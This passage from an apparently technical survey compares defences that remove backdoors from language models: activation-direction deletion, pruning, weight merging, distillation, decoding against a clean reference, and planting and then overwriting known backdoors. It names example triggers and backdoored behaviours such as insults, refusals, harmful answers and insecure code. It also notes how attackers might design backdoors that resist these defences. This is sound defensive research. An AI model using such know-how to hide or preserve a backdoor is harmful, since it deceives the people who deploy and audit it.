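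The direction is also harder to measure in this case. Comparing triggered refusals with ordinary answers would mostly recover the refusal direction, so Kim and colleagues put the same ordinary answer after both versions of each prompt. Any remaining difference must come from the trigger. In Gemma, this signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker than the one from the insult backdoor, so a poorly estimated direction could explain some of the failures.

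Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes, using the Gemma insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger:

| Version | ASR after | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for refusal | 5.5% | +14.0 |
| Protecting the main refusal direction only | 2.0% | +11.6 |
| Protecting all four, without the drift correction | 2.0% | +6.7 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | +5.8 |

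Protecting all four directions accounted for most of the improvement. The drift correction made a difference of only about seven answers out of 749, which may be noise. Extending the edits to all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely and limited the rise in harmful answers to 2.1 points, but increased the loss of general ability from 0.2% to 4.1%.

The method also reduced the ASR of the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In two 4-billion-parameter models that had learned the backdoor through full fine-tuning instead of an adapter, the ASR fell to 5% and 2%. The backdoor therefore stayed concentrated along one direction per layer even when training could change every weight.

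### Has the model stopped recognising the trigger?

NEEDLE may suppress the backdoor's response more than it removes the backdoor. For the insult and code backdoors, it estimates the direction from the words of the response, so the edit might work mainly by making those words hard to produce. In the Gemma insult model, before the edit, the trigger moved the activations at layer 30 about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. The edit returned them to the clean position along that direction, but their component in the refusal subspace remained higher than for clean prompts, so the model was still processing the trigger differently from ordinary text.

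Kim and colleagues' first condition for a repair is that the edited model's triggered answers be close to the original model's clean ones, but they don't measure this. They score insults and refusals by keywords, which catches more variants than matching an exact phrase, as Yu and colleagues do. For the code backdoor, however, they would count an output with a slightly different key as a repair.

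If the direction does mostly encode the response, any string that reliably produces the same response should give a similar direction. A defender who has only a proxy trigger might then be able to disable the original trigger by removing the direction found with the proxy. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers for the same behaviour cause similar shifts, which is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues used only the true triggers, so removal using a proxy remains to be tested.

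Backdoors with varied responses may be harder to remove this way, because averaging preserves only what the responses have in common. All six of NEEDLE's backdoors produce a fixed sentence or line of code. Yu and colleagues' harmful-answer backdoors produce less uniform responses. Subtracting the vector nearly eliminated these responses in Llama-2, but they still appeared more than half the time in Qwen2.5.

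## Pruning, merging and distillation

NEEDLE needs the trigger to find the direction it deletes. A defender without the trigger can still change the model more broadly, hoping to remove the backdoor while keeping the model's ordinary abilities. Pruning deletes parts of the network, merging averages its weights with those of other models, and distillation trains one model to imitate another. Researchers developed many of these methods for classifiers, and pruning in particular works much less well on models that write text.

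### Pruning idle units and suspicious heads

Kang Liu and colleagues introduced fine-pruning in 2018. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on clean inputs and record how active each unit is.
2. Delete the least active units until accuracy on clean data starts to fall.
3. Fine-tune what is left on clean data.

A large network has more units than its task requires, so a model trained on poisoned data may use spare units to respond to the trigger. Those units have low activations on clean inputs, so a defender can find them using only clean data and delete them with little loss of performance.

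Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, tested pruning on text classifiers with five kinds of trigger. They stopped pruning when clean accuracy had dropped by 4%, according to the paper's longer 2025 version. The attack success rate fell from above 90% to 21–39% in BERT, a small, older model, and from 76–89% to 32–58% in Llama-2 7B.

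PURE, a 2024 method, prunes attention heads instead. In a backdoored BERT classifier, the token used to classify the text can direct most of its attention to a trigger word. PURE prunes the heads prone to this while accuracy on clean data stays above a set level, and normalises the attention of the remaining heads. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it left an ASR of 17–35% in BERT and 28–47% in Llama-2. They argue that it is weaker against whole-sentence triggers because these spread attention over many words, so no head stands out.

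The best rule for choosing which heads to prune also seems to depend on the type of trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the type can't tell which rule to use. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six rules, none of which needs the trigger or a clean reference model. Ranking heads by gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while reinforcement learning and a Bayesian measure of uncertainty did better against triggers based on writing style.

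Jin and colleagues' own method repairs heads instead of deleting them. They noticed that a trigger makes many heads attend to the same tokens. In a Llama-2 model with a rare-word trigger, the 99th percentile of the similarity between pairs of heads was 0.915 on clean inputs and 0.992 on triggered ones. The method works as follows:

1. Monitor the inputs the model receives, and stop at one that makes the heads unusually alike.
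2. On that input, give each head $h$ a safety score
$$S_h=1-\Big[\alpha\,\max_{j\neq h}\cos(A_h,A_j)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\Big]$$
where $A_h$ is the head's attention pattern and $G_h$ measures how strongly its output affects the loss. A head that resembles another and matters to the answer gets a low score.
3. Train the low-scoring heads to match the average attention pattern of the high-scoring ones.
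4. Fine-tune on a few clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for the suspicious heads than for the safe ones.

On Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B models that insult the user or refuse requests, this reduced the ASR from 86–99% to 9–26%. Fine-tuning without the alignment step left it at 31–69%. The method did better on refusals than on insults, where the competing defence GraCeFul left a lower ASR in five of six cases.

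The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to receive an input that contains it, because there is nothing to align until then. A company that filters a steady stream of requests might catch one. If the backdoor is triggered by a rare event, the repair would start only after the attack had begun.

### Why generative models resist pruning

Li and Kim looked for where a Llama-2-7B-Chat model stores its backdoor. They had installed the backdoor themselves, so they could undo the resulting weight changes in one part of the model and leave the changes elsewhere in place.

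- Undoing all the changes to attention left the backdoor working.
- Undoing all the changes to the MLPs removed it.
- Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers left it working, wherever those layers were. With 12 or more it disappeared. If the attention changes were gone too, four to six layers were enough.
- Moving the MLP changes to different layers left it working.

Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and response redundantly and that attention amplifies the trigger. They also say that any single layer can activate the backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it disappeared while 20 of the 32 layers still had their changes. A simpler explanation is that many layers each push the residual stream slightly towards the response, which appears once the total is large enough. That would also explain why the order of the layers hardly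 matters. NEEDLE could then work on such models because many layers can write to the same direction, so deleting that direction removes the backdoor even when deleting a few layers does not.

The MLP units that carry the backdoor also process ordinary text, so pruning methods that look for units inactive on clean prompts miss them. Removing enough of these units to stop the backdoor response damages the model. Triggers can also be harder to spot in the attention patterns of a text-generating model than in those of a classifier, because the classifier makes only one decision, while the generative model makes one at every token and its attention shifts with each word it has written.

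Li and Kim's tests of pruning support this. By "pruning" they mean removing the smallest weights, and by "fine-pruning" they mean removing units that matter little on clean inputs and then fine-tuning. The figures are averages over five triggers.

| Backdoor response | Model | No defence | Pruning | Fine-pruning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Llama-2 7B | 28.2% | 13.4% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
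| Insult | Llama-2 13B | 52.4% | 44.1% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Refusal | Llama-2 7B | 82.0% | 65.8% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| Refusal | Llama-2 13B | 87.7% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 26.5% |

(Three of the paper's printed averages do not match its individual rates, and the table follows the individual rates.)

### BD-VAX

BD-VAX, in the last column, is Li and Kim's own method. It also deletes parts of the model, but selects them based on where new backdoors end up.

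1. Make two copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one on clean examples and the other on the same examples plus a planted backdoor, such as "PurpleWolf" producing "You are garbage!".
2. Subtract the weights of the first copy from those of the second. Call the difference $\Delta_i$.
3. Repeat with different clean data, triggers and responses. Li and Kim use six pairs.
4. Score every channel $j$ (a hidden unit of an MLP, with its weights) by the size of its changes and by how well they agree across the $N$ pairs:
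$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$
5. Reset the highest-scoring channels to random values: 3% of them in the 7B model and 8% in the 13B model. If the defender can change only an adapter, set 35% or 40% of its MLP updates to zero.
6. Fine-tune on about 200 clean examples for five passes.

Both copies in a pair contain the attacker's backdoor, so it mostly cancels in the subtraction, and the method needs no clean reference model. The remaining difference reflects only the planted backdoors, so the method relies on the attacker's backdoor using the same channels as they do.

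Using more pairs lowered the ASR. For refusals in the 7B model with adapter-only access, it fell from 41% with one pair to 11% with six. Agreement between pairs mattered much less than the idea of a shared "signature" implies. Ranking channels only by the size of their changes left an ASR of 10.3%, compared with 77.0% for ranking only by agreement and 10.7% for the combined score. With $\lambda=0.01$, agreement can add at most 0.01 to a channel's score. The only visible benefit of including agreement was about half a point of average accuracy on ordinary tasks.

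Li and Kim's examples of planted responses are insults much like the attacker's "You are stupid!", so it would be useful to know how well the method works when the planted and hidden responses have nothing in common. On Mistral 7B they also had to allow for suppressing attention heads, which fits poorly with their view that the MLPs hold the link. The share of channels to reset is also hard to choose, because it varies by model and a defender without the trigger can't watch the attack success rate fall.

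BD-VAX did worse when Kim and colleagues tested it on six backdoors in each of two newer 4-billion-parameter models. It left an average ASR of 37.6% on Gemma-3 and 27.8% on Qwen3, with standard deviations of about 35 and 29 points, so it worked on some backdoors and failed on others. That was still much better than clean fine-tuning, which left 69% and 65%. General ability rose slightly in both models. In Li and Kim's own 7B insult model, with full access, BD-VAX restored most of the conversation score lost to the attack, but less than half of the lost accuracy on school mathematics problems. That accuracy was 23.0% in the clean model, 13.6% after the attack and 17.6% after BD-VAX.

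ProtoPurify, which Chen and colleagues propose for companies that clean other people's models, also learns from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It condenses the differences into a "prototype", finds the layers where the suspect model matches the prototype, and suppresses only the matching components, by an adjustable amount. A model without a backdoor matches the prototype only weakly, so treatment should do it little harm, which matters for a service whose customers mostly submit clean models. Bouger and colleagues also plant known backdoors, but then remove them in the hope of removing unknown ones too.

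### Finding the neurons with a substitute trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, prune far less of the model, about 0.1% of its neurons. Their method, DeCNIP, is for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. It first uses a search based on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each MLP neuron's average activation on harmful requests with these strings, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on requests without them, $A_{\text{normal}}$. A neuron counts as critical if it is positive in both cases and

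$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

In some parts of the MLP, a neuron also counts as critical if its activation changes sign by more than $\eta$. DeCNIP multiplies the weights of critical neurons by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. This discrepancy matters because the paper also reports that very small factors ruined the model's general ability.

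Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.5%. The average was 29.9% after a pruning method designed for compressing models, 31.8% after PURE and 44.6% after CROW. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, DeCNIP cut the average from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The 2.5% is for the attackers' own triggers, although the strings DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish unrelated to them. This is the most direct evidence so far that a repair based on proxy triggers can disable the original. However, the search kept only strings that were at least 90% as effective as the original trigger, a standard that a real defender couldn't apply. The strings may also have been ordinary jailbreaks, and Li, Han and colleagues did not run the search on clean models to find out. If they were, DeCNIP made the models harder to jailbreak by any route, which would help against this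 kind of backdoor but not against one that writes insecure code. Fine-tuning on safety examples alone reduced the average ASR to between 1% and 3% in three of the five models, but left more than half of the attacks working in the two Llama models.

The small number of neurons can be consistent with Li and Kim's finding that backdoors are spread widely. DeCNIP looks for critical neurons in every layer, and a backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers only has to suppress the model's existing refusals.

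### Merging

The simplest merge mixes the weights of the suspect model with those of the clean pretrained model it came from. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Fine-mixing as doing this and then fine-tuning the result on a small clean dataset. Mixing weakens everything the original fine-tuning added, including the backdoor, and the second round of fine-tuning restores the useful part. The method requires the clean pretrained weights.

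Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, drop that requirement and the retraining. They average the suspect model with other models trained for the same task, which may have backdoors of their own:

$$W'=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_k$$

Suppose all $n$ models started from the same weights $W_0$. Write $T_k$ for the change that model $k$'s ordinary training made and $B$ for the change that installs a particular backdoor, which $m$ of the models contain. If these changes simply add up, then

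$$W'=W_0+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}T_k+\frac mn B$$

The models learned the same task, so their $T_k$ should be similar, and averaging should preserve most of $T_k$. Averaging shrinks a backdoor found in only one of six models to a sixth of its size. If all six share the backdoor, $m=n$ and the average keeps all of it.

Arora and colleagues trained BERT to classify film reviews, making five backdoored versions with different triggers and one clean version. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each trigger.

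| Trigger | Backdoored model | Merged with the clean model | Five backdoored models merged | All six merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

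Merging five poisoned models was safer than merging one poisoned model with a clean one, as expected, since averaging shrinks each backdoor to a fifth instead of a half. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. The last column gives the baseline for a clean model, which also makes mistakes on rewritten reviews. Compared with that baseline, merging all six models removed nearly all of the effect of most triggers.

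The size of the backdoor matters too. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes and the clean one for three, merging the two left an ASR of 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training presumably made $B$ larger, so half of it was still enough for the attack to work.

Merging also worked in a few tests on text generation. Arora and colleagues took a poisoned model from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 and averaged it with a clean one. The share of triggered prompts that produced the target string fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. On four tests of general ability, the merged model scored between the two originals. An exact string is probably easy to disrupt, since a small change in the weights can break the sequence of words. The defender in this test could also have used the clean model alone, which scored better than the merged one on every measure.

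None of these tests merged models that shared a backdoor. Arora and colleagues poisoned one BERT model before fine-tuning it on clean data, and merging removed the backdoor, but the other models in the merge had different backdoors. If the base model contains the backdoor, every model being merged inherits $B$, and averaging a hundred of them would not dilute it. Public models that learned from the same poisoned web pages could have the same problem. Merging also requires models with the same architecture and the same kind of output.

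*Lethe* (2025) suits a defender who can't find such models. It trains a benign model on a small clean dataset, less than a tenth of the training samples, and merges it with the suspect model. The benign model has to start from clean weights, because one fine-tuned from the suspect model would also contain the backdoor.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, its internal features or both. A typical loss is

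$$L=\sum_{x\in D}\Big[-\log p_S(y\mid x)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\gamma\,\lVert h_T(x)-P\,h_S(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $S$ is the student, $T$ is the teacher, and $P$ is a matrix that converts the student's features to the size of the teacher's.

A defender can use distillation to clean a model by making it the student of a clean teacher. The teacher may be much smaller than the student, as in W2SDefense, a weak-to-strong method by Shuai Zhao and colleagues. They fine-tune a small language model on clean data for the task, then use it to guide the training of the large suspect model, updating only a small set of added weights. Training a small teacher from a source the defender trusts takes little compute, whereas a clean model as capable as the suspect may not exist.

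Whether the student ends up with the backdoor depends on its initial weights, the teacher and the prompts in $D$. If the student already has the backdoor and $D$ contains no triggers, training gives it no direct signal to drop the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning has the same weakness. Matching the teacher's features may disturb the backdoor more than matching its answers does, because it constrains the student's internal computation. If $D$ does contain triggered prompts and the teacher is clean, distillation is a form of overwriting, since it trains the student to give normal answers to those prompts.

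The defender can also use the suspect model as the teacher and train a fresh student on its answers. If a prompt contains the trigger, the teacher gives the backdoor response and the student learns it. Answers to prompts without the trigger don't teach the backdoor directly, so the defender should write new prompts rather than reuse the attacker's dataset, which may contain the trigger.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher in a third way. It first runs a detector to pick out poisoned inputs, then trains the student to differ from its teacher on those inputs, updating only part of the weights. This needs no clean model, but it needs poisoned samples and a detector that finds them. Like gradient ascent, it could also shift the trigger to a different wrong output.

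### Consulting a clean model during generation

*CleanGen* requires no training but uses a clean reference model. A backdoored model gives the words the attacker wants a much higher probability than the reference does. At each step, CleanGen compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the suspect model's next token. If the ratio of the suspect model's probability to the reference's is too high, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference's choice, and the suspect model continues from there.

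The reference can be a weaker model, and *CleanGen* reports good results with references built on several different base models. The method also worked when the reference had a different backdoor. If both models had the same backdoor, they would agree on the attacker's words, and no token would look suspicious.

More attacks succeeded against CleanGen in later tests. It left an ASR of 20–34% on the insult and refusal backdoors in Jin and colleagues' comparison and an average of 37.9% on Li, Han and colleagues' harmful-answer backdoors. One likely reason is that the reference model's predictions depend on the words already generated. After "I'm sorry, but", any chat model would assign a high probability to the rest of a refusal, so CleanGen has to catch the response in its first few words.

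Leaving the weights unchanged, as CleanGen does, protects the model's other abilities. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* found that some backdoored models scored higher on the MMLU exam with CleanGen than the baseline did. The paper suggests that training in the backdoor had also improved the model, and that CROW removed some of that improvement along with the backdoor. However, CleanGen only suppresses the backdoored response and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

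## Planting and removing known backdoors to reach unknown ones

Li and Kim plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find the channels that backdoors use. A simpler approach is to plant a backdoor in the suspect model itself and then overwrite it, in the hope of removing the unknown backdoor too. The planted backdoor is easy to overwrite because the defender chose its trigger. Unlike clean fine-tuning, overwriting directly changes the weights that let a trigger control the answer. If the attacker's backdoor depends on the same weights, it should weaken too.

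### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues tested whether this side effect exists. They trained eight backdoors into two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which switched the text to French. The other seven triggers switched it to German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They also used two Gaperon models, whose developers had deliberately put in the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and added the other six.

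They then removed one backdoor at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of ordinary web texts and keeping the original continuations. Twenty steps of 1,024 texts each gave the model only about 200 triggered examples.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, which had worked nearly every time. Removing either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing "BOB" hardly affected it. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer, since the backdoors still worked after the control run on clean text.

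The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, their average attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 1 after backdoors from other classes were removed, although removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They may also be easier to learn than writing in French, so the same training leaves a stronger backdoor.

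The transfer could partly come from the triggers' shared form, since a model might learn to ignore any group of three rare words. To check this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair, which was not among the pairs with the strongest transfer in the original experiment.

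Gaperon comes closest to a defender's situation, because its language backdoors were there before the others. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. In the Qwen and Llama models, all eight backdoors were planted during the same 50 training steps, which may have made them more likely to share weights.

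The removals changed scores on the MMLU exam by about half a point or less in five of the six models. In some models, scores fell more during planting. Qwen3 8B's score dropped from 74.7% to 70.0%, and the control run didn't restore it. Bouger and colleagues attribute this drop to the web text rather than the backdoors, but a defender who planted backdoors this way would still see it.

### Cross Activation Shift Distance

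To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compare how much each one changes the model's activations. Let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the output of component $\ell$ (an attention head or an MLP) at the last token of $x$ before any removal, and $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ its output after removing backdoor $i$. The average shift over a set of prompts $D$ is

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big)\Big)$$

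The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between two removals adds up the differences between their shifts:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(D)=\sum_{\ell}\Big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D)-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}(D)\Big|$$

$D$ consists of texts ending in the French trigger, and the reference $j$ is the removal of the French backdoor. This comparison is meant to show why removing the German backdoor affects the French one. Suppose a model has three components and the French removal shifts them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the German removal shifts them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, its distance from the French removal is 0.1. If the "BOB" removal shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0, its distance is 0.8.

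In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed higher. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.91 for this backdoor. The reported average correlations for the four Qwen and Llama models were between 0.88 and 0.95, and the correlation for the larger Gaperon model was 0.72. The relationship looked like a threshold, with the ASR staying high until CASD became small enough and then dropping sharply.

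CASD explains less than these correlations suggest. It measures activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write French or English. A removal that stops the French response has to change those activations, so a low CASD may partly reflect the removal's success. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that moved the activations in opposite directions could have a distance of zero. A defender can't use CASD to choose which backdoors to plant, because computing it requires the unknown trigger.

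### Planting a backdoor with the same response

Iwahana and colleagues tested the complete defence on models that already had a backdoor for answering harmful requests:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include 200 refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

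Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one GPU. The table gives the ASR of the unknown backdoor before planting and after removal.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

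Fine-tuning the Llama models on refusals alone left ASRs of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%, so most of the effect on the first two triggers came from something else. Planting the known backdoor may not have been the cause, and no control tested this by skipping that step and training the models directly to refuse requests containing "BadMagic". In the Llama model whose trigger was a random string, adding "BadMagic" already made the model comply with a third of harmful requests before the planting, so training it to refuse those requests might have weakened the attacker's backdoor anyway.

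This problem is worse in a second experiment, where the planted trigger was a biblical writing style. Before planting, harmful requests in that style already got past the models' refusals 72% to 86% of the time, even in models whose backdoors had nothing to do with style. The low attack success rates afterwards are therefore weak evidence that planting helps.

When the model learned the planted backdoor in the same training as the attacker's, the method also worked against three unknown backdoors at once, reducing each one's success rate to at most 4%, and on Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. Removing a backdoor that made Llama give wrong answers to mathematics problems raised its accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%. The method mostly preserved helpfulness, though Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10 when the defender treated a finished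 model.

Iwahana and colleagues also checked whether similar answers explain why the two triggers shift activations in similar directions. They selected 16 requests for which both triggers and a jailbreak string found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) produced nearly the same answers. The shifts from the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the shift from the GCG string. This is fairly good evidence of a shared mechanism, but the model had learned both backdoors together, and a defender who starts with a finished model can't reproduce that condition.

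### Locphylax

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called Locphylax. It plants two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both produce the neutral sentence "What can I say", without trying to match the attacker's response.

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with each planted trigger. Add a clustering loss that pulls the two triggers' activations together in the final layer:
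$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k\in\{1,2\}}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\Big)$$
Here $I_k$ is the set of $n_k$ examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is an example's final-layer activation, $\mu_k$ is the average for trigger $k$, and $k'$ is the other trigger.
2. Fine-tune the model to give correct answers both to clean prompts and to prompts with the planted triggers. Lin and colleagues call this recovery fine-tuning.

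After the first step, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say". The second step corrects that answer for all three triggers. A model from the SaTML 2024 contest originally gave hacking instructions when the request contained its trigger, "CalatheaOrnata". It answered "What can I say" after the first step and refused after the second.

The main tests used backdoors that put "Aha" before the answer in a film-review classification task:

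| Unknown trigger | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 90.2% → 0.6% | 88.4% → 7.5% | 98.0% → 8.3% |
| "Current year 2024" | 96.6% → 9.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | 100% → 7.8% | 94.5% → 1.3% | 100% → 5.0% |

The average afterwards was 4.4%, whereas clean fine-tuning left averages of 41% on Mistral and about 90% on the other two models. Locphylax left at most 8.3% on backdoors installed through preference training or by editing the weights directly, but 23.1% on one triggered by sentence structure. Accuracy on clean reviews and on MMLU didn't fall on average.

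Lin and colleagues attribute the method's success to the clustering of old and new triggers in the final layer. But the clustering may only reflect the shared response, as with the similar shifts that Iwahana and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues' ablations of attention heads are better evidence. In a Qwen model, the attacker's trigger depended most on heads in layer 18 before planting and on heads in layer 4 afterwards. The most important heads for the planted triggers were also in layer 4, so the attacker's trigger seems to have started using the same route through the model. It would help to know how often the attacker's trigger produced the planted sentence after the first step, with and without the clustering loss, but they don't report this.

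### How similar the planted backdoor must be

In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, the response matters much more than the trigger. They repeated the defence against harmful answers with the same two triggers, but with a planted backdoor that insulted the user. These figures give the unknown backdoor's ASR before and after the planted one was removed, for models that learned both backdoors in one training run.

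| Planted response | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 76.8% → 1.0% | 81.8% → 2.0% | 80.8% → 1.0% |
| Insult | 79.8% → 61.6% | 82.8% → 48.5% | 82.8% → 83.8% |

The rate of planted insults fell to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who tested only the planted trigger would have thought the treatment had worked.

This seems to conflict with Locphylax, where a neutral sentence was enough to remove backdoors with different responses. The order of training may explain the difference. Iwahana and colleagues trained both backdoors at once, so the model learned from the data to keep them apart. Locphylax plants its triggers later, when training no longer includes examples that reinforce the attacker's response. The prompts may also matter. The insults appeared on harmless requests and the unknown backdoor acted on harmful ones, while Lin and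 colleagues assume that the defender has clean data from the model's training. Planting an insult backdoor on harmful requests in an already poisoned model would help separate these explanations.

Lin and colleagues say their defender needs no knowledge of the trigger, the response or the method of attack. The procedure itself requires none, but the clean data still has to cover the prompts on which the backdoor acts. A defender who planted triggers only in film reviews would have little reason to expect to remove a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year.

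Planting several different backdoors is a sensible precaution, and Li and Kim also got better results with more of them. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting one backdoor for each kind of response the defender fears, though they haven't tested this and expect it to require more resources and possibly harm the model. Chen and colleagues avoid having to guess the response by preparing several prototypes and picking the one most similar to the suspect model's changes. They report that ASRs fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. But this can only help with backdoors that resemble one of the prototypes, and a goal that nobody planted may not resemble any of them.

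An attacker could also try to make a backdoor unlike the ones defenders usually plant. Bouger and colleagues warn that their results could guide such an attack. The defender has some advantage because the attacker must finish the backdoor before the defender chooses what to plant.

### What planting leaves behind

The planted backdoor usually stops working. In Iwahana and colleagues' main tests, its trigger produced harmful answers at most 3% of the time after removal, about the same rate as for requests without a trigger. Lin and colleagues' method adds two backdoors to every model it treats, but they don't report how often the planted triggers still work after recovery.

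These low rates show that the backdoors were suppressed, but not necessarily removed. The defender can keep testing the planted trigger, but not the attacker's unknown one. Testing variants of the planted trigger would also be useful, since a model that refuses after "BadMagic" might still respond to a similar word. None of these studies reports testing variants.

Planting backdoors can also make a model less safe before removal starts. In one Qwen model, planting raised the share of harmful requests answered without any trigger from 23% to 37%, and removal then reduced that share to 1%. A defender who stopped after planting, or released the wrong copy, would have made the model worse. Li and Kim's method avoids this risk because it plants the backdoors only in copies, which the defender can delete afterwards.

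## Triggers made of meaning, context or time

Training a model to ignore the trigger "BadMagic" may also remove a backdoor triggered by another inserted string. But an attacker can choose a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a topic, a language, a writing style, the user's location or the date. Iwahana and colleagues distinguish style triggers, which rewrite a sentence but keep its meaning, from syntax triggers, which put it into a particular grammatical structure. Chen and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to a meaning, an intent or a topic, without any added text.

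### How these triggers differ from a string

Suppose a model insults every user who writes in French. Two French prompts may have no words in common, so a scanner that looks for recurring strings has no string to find. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) might still find a string that produces the insult, but countless other inputs would produce it too.

Prompts with and without the trigger are also harder to compare when the trigger is a topic. A defender can add or delete "BadMagic", translate a French prompt, or change a date, but a question about Joe Biden has no counterpart without him. Kim and colleagues' first condition for a repair, that the model answer as if the trigger were absent, therefore has no clear meaning for such a trigger. The defender would have to compare the answers with those of a clean model, or with answers about similar politicians.

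A third difference is that the model needs to recognise the trigger for legitimate reasons. Let $s$ be the change in activations that any model needs in order to understand French, and $v$ the change that the backdoor adds. The average difference between French and English prompts is then

$$\delta=s+v$$

Deleting $\delta$ does little harm when the trigger is "BadMagic", because $s$ is small, but it could damage the model's French when the trigger is French text. A defender with a clean reference model could estimate $s$ in that model and subtract it, if the two models' activations are comparable. NEEDLE's formula for protecting refusal directions could in principle protect language directions instead.

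Two studies of the Gaperon models differ on how much a backdoor shares with normal language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the two share attention heads. In the most strongly shared heads, the average outputs for triggered text and for ordinary text in the target language had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal from a nine-token Latin trigger crosses the network in a subspace that normal language processing does not interfere with. A defence that looked for language-like activations in the middle layers would miss this signal. The findings can both be true, since one head can write to several directions. However, the triggers in both studies are fixed strings, and the change of language is the model's response to them.

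Broad triggers also have a weakness. If a share $q$ of ordinary prompts meets the condition, a test with $n$ random prompts sets off a reliable backdoor with probability
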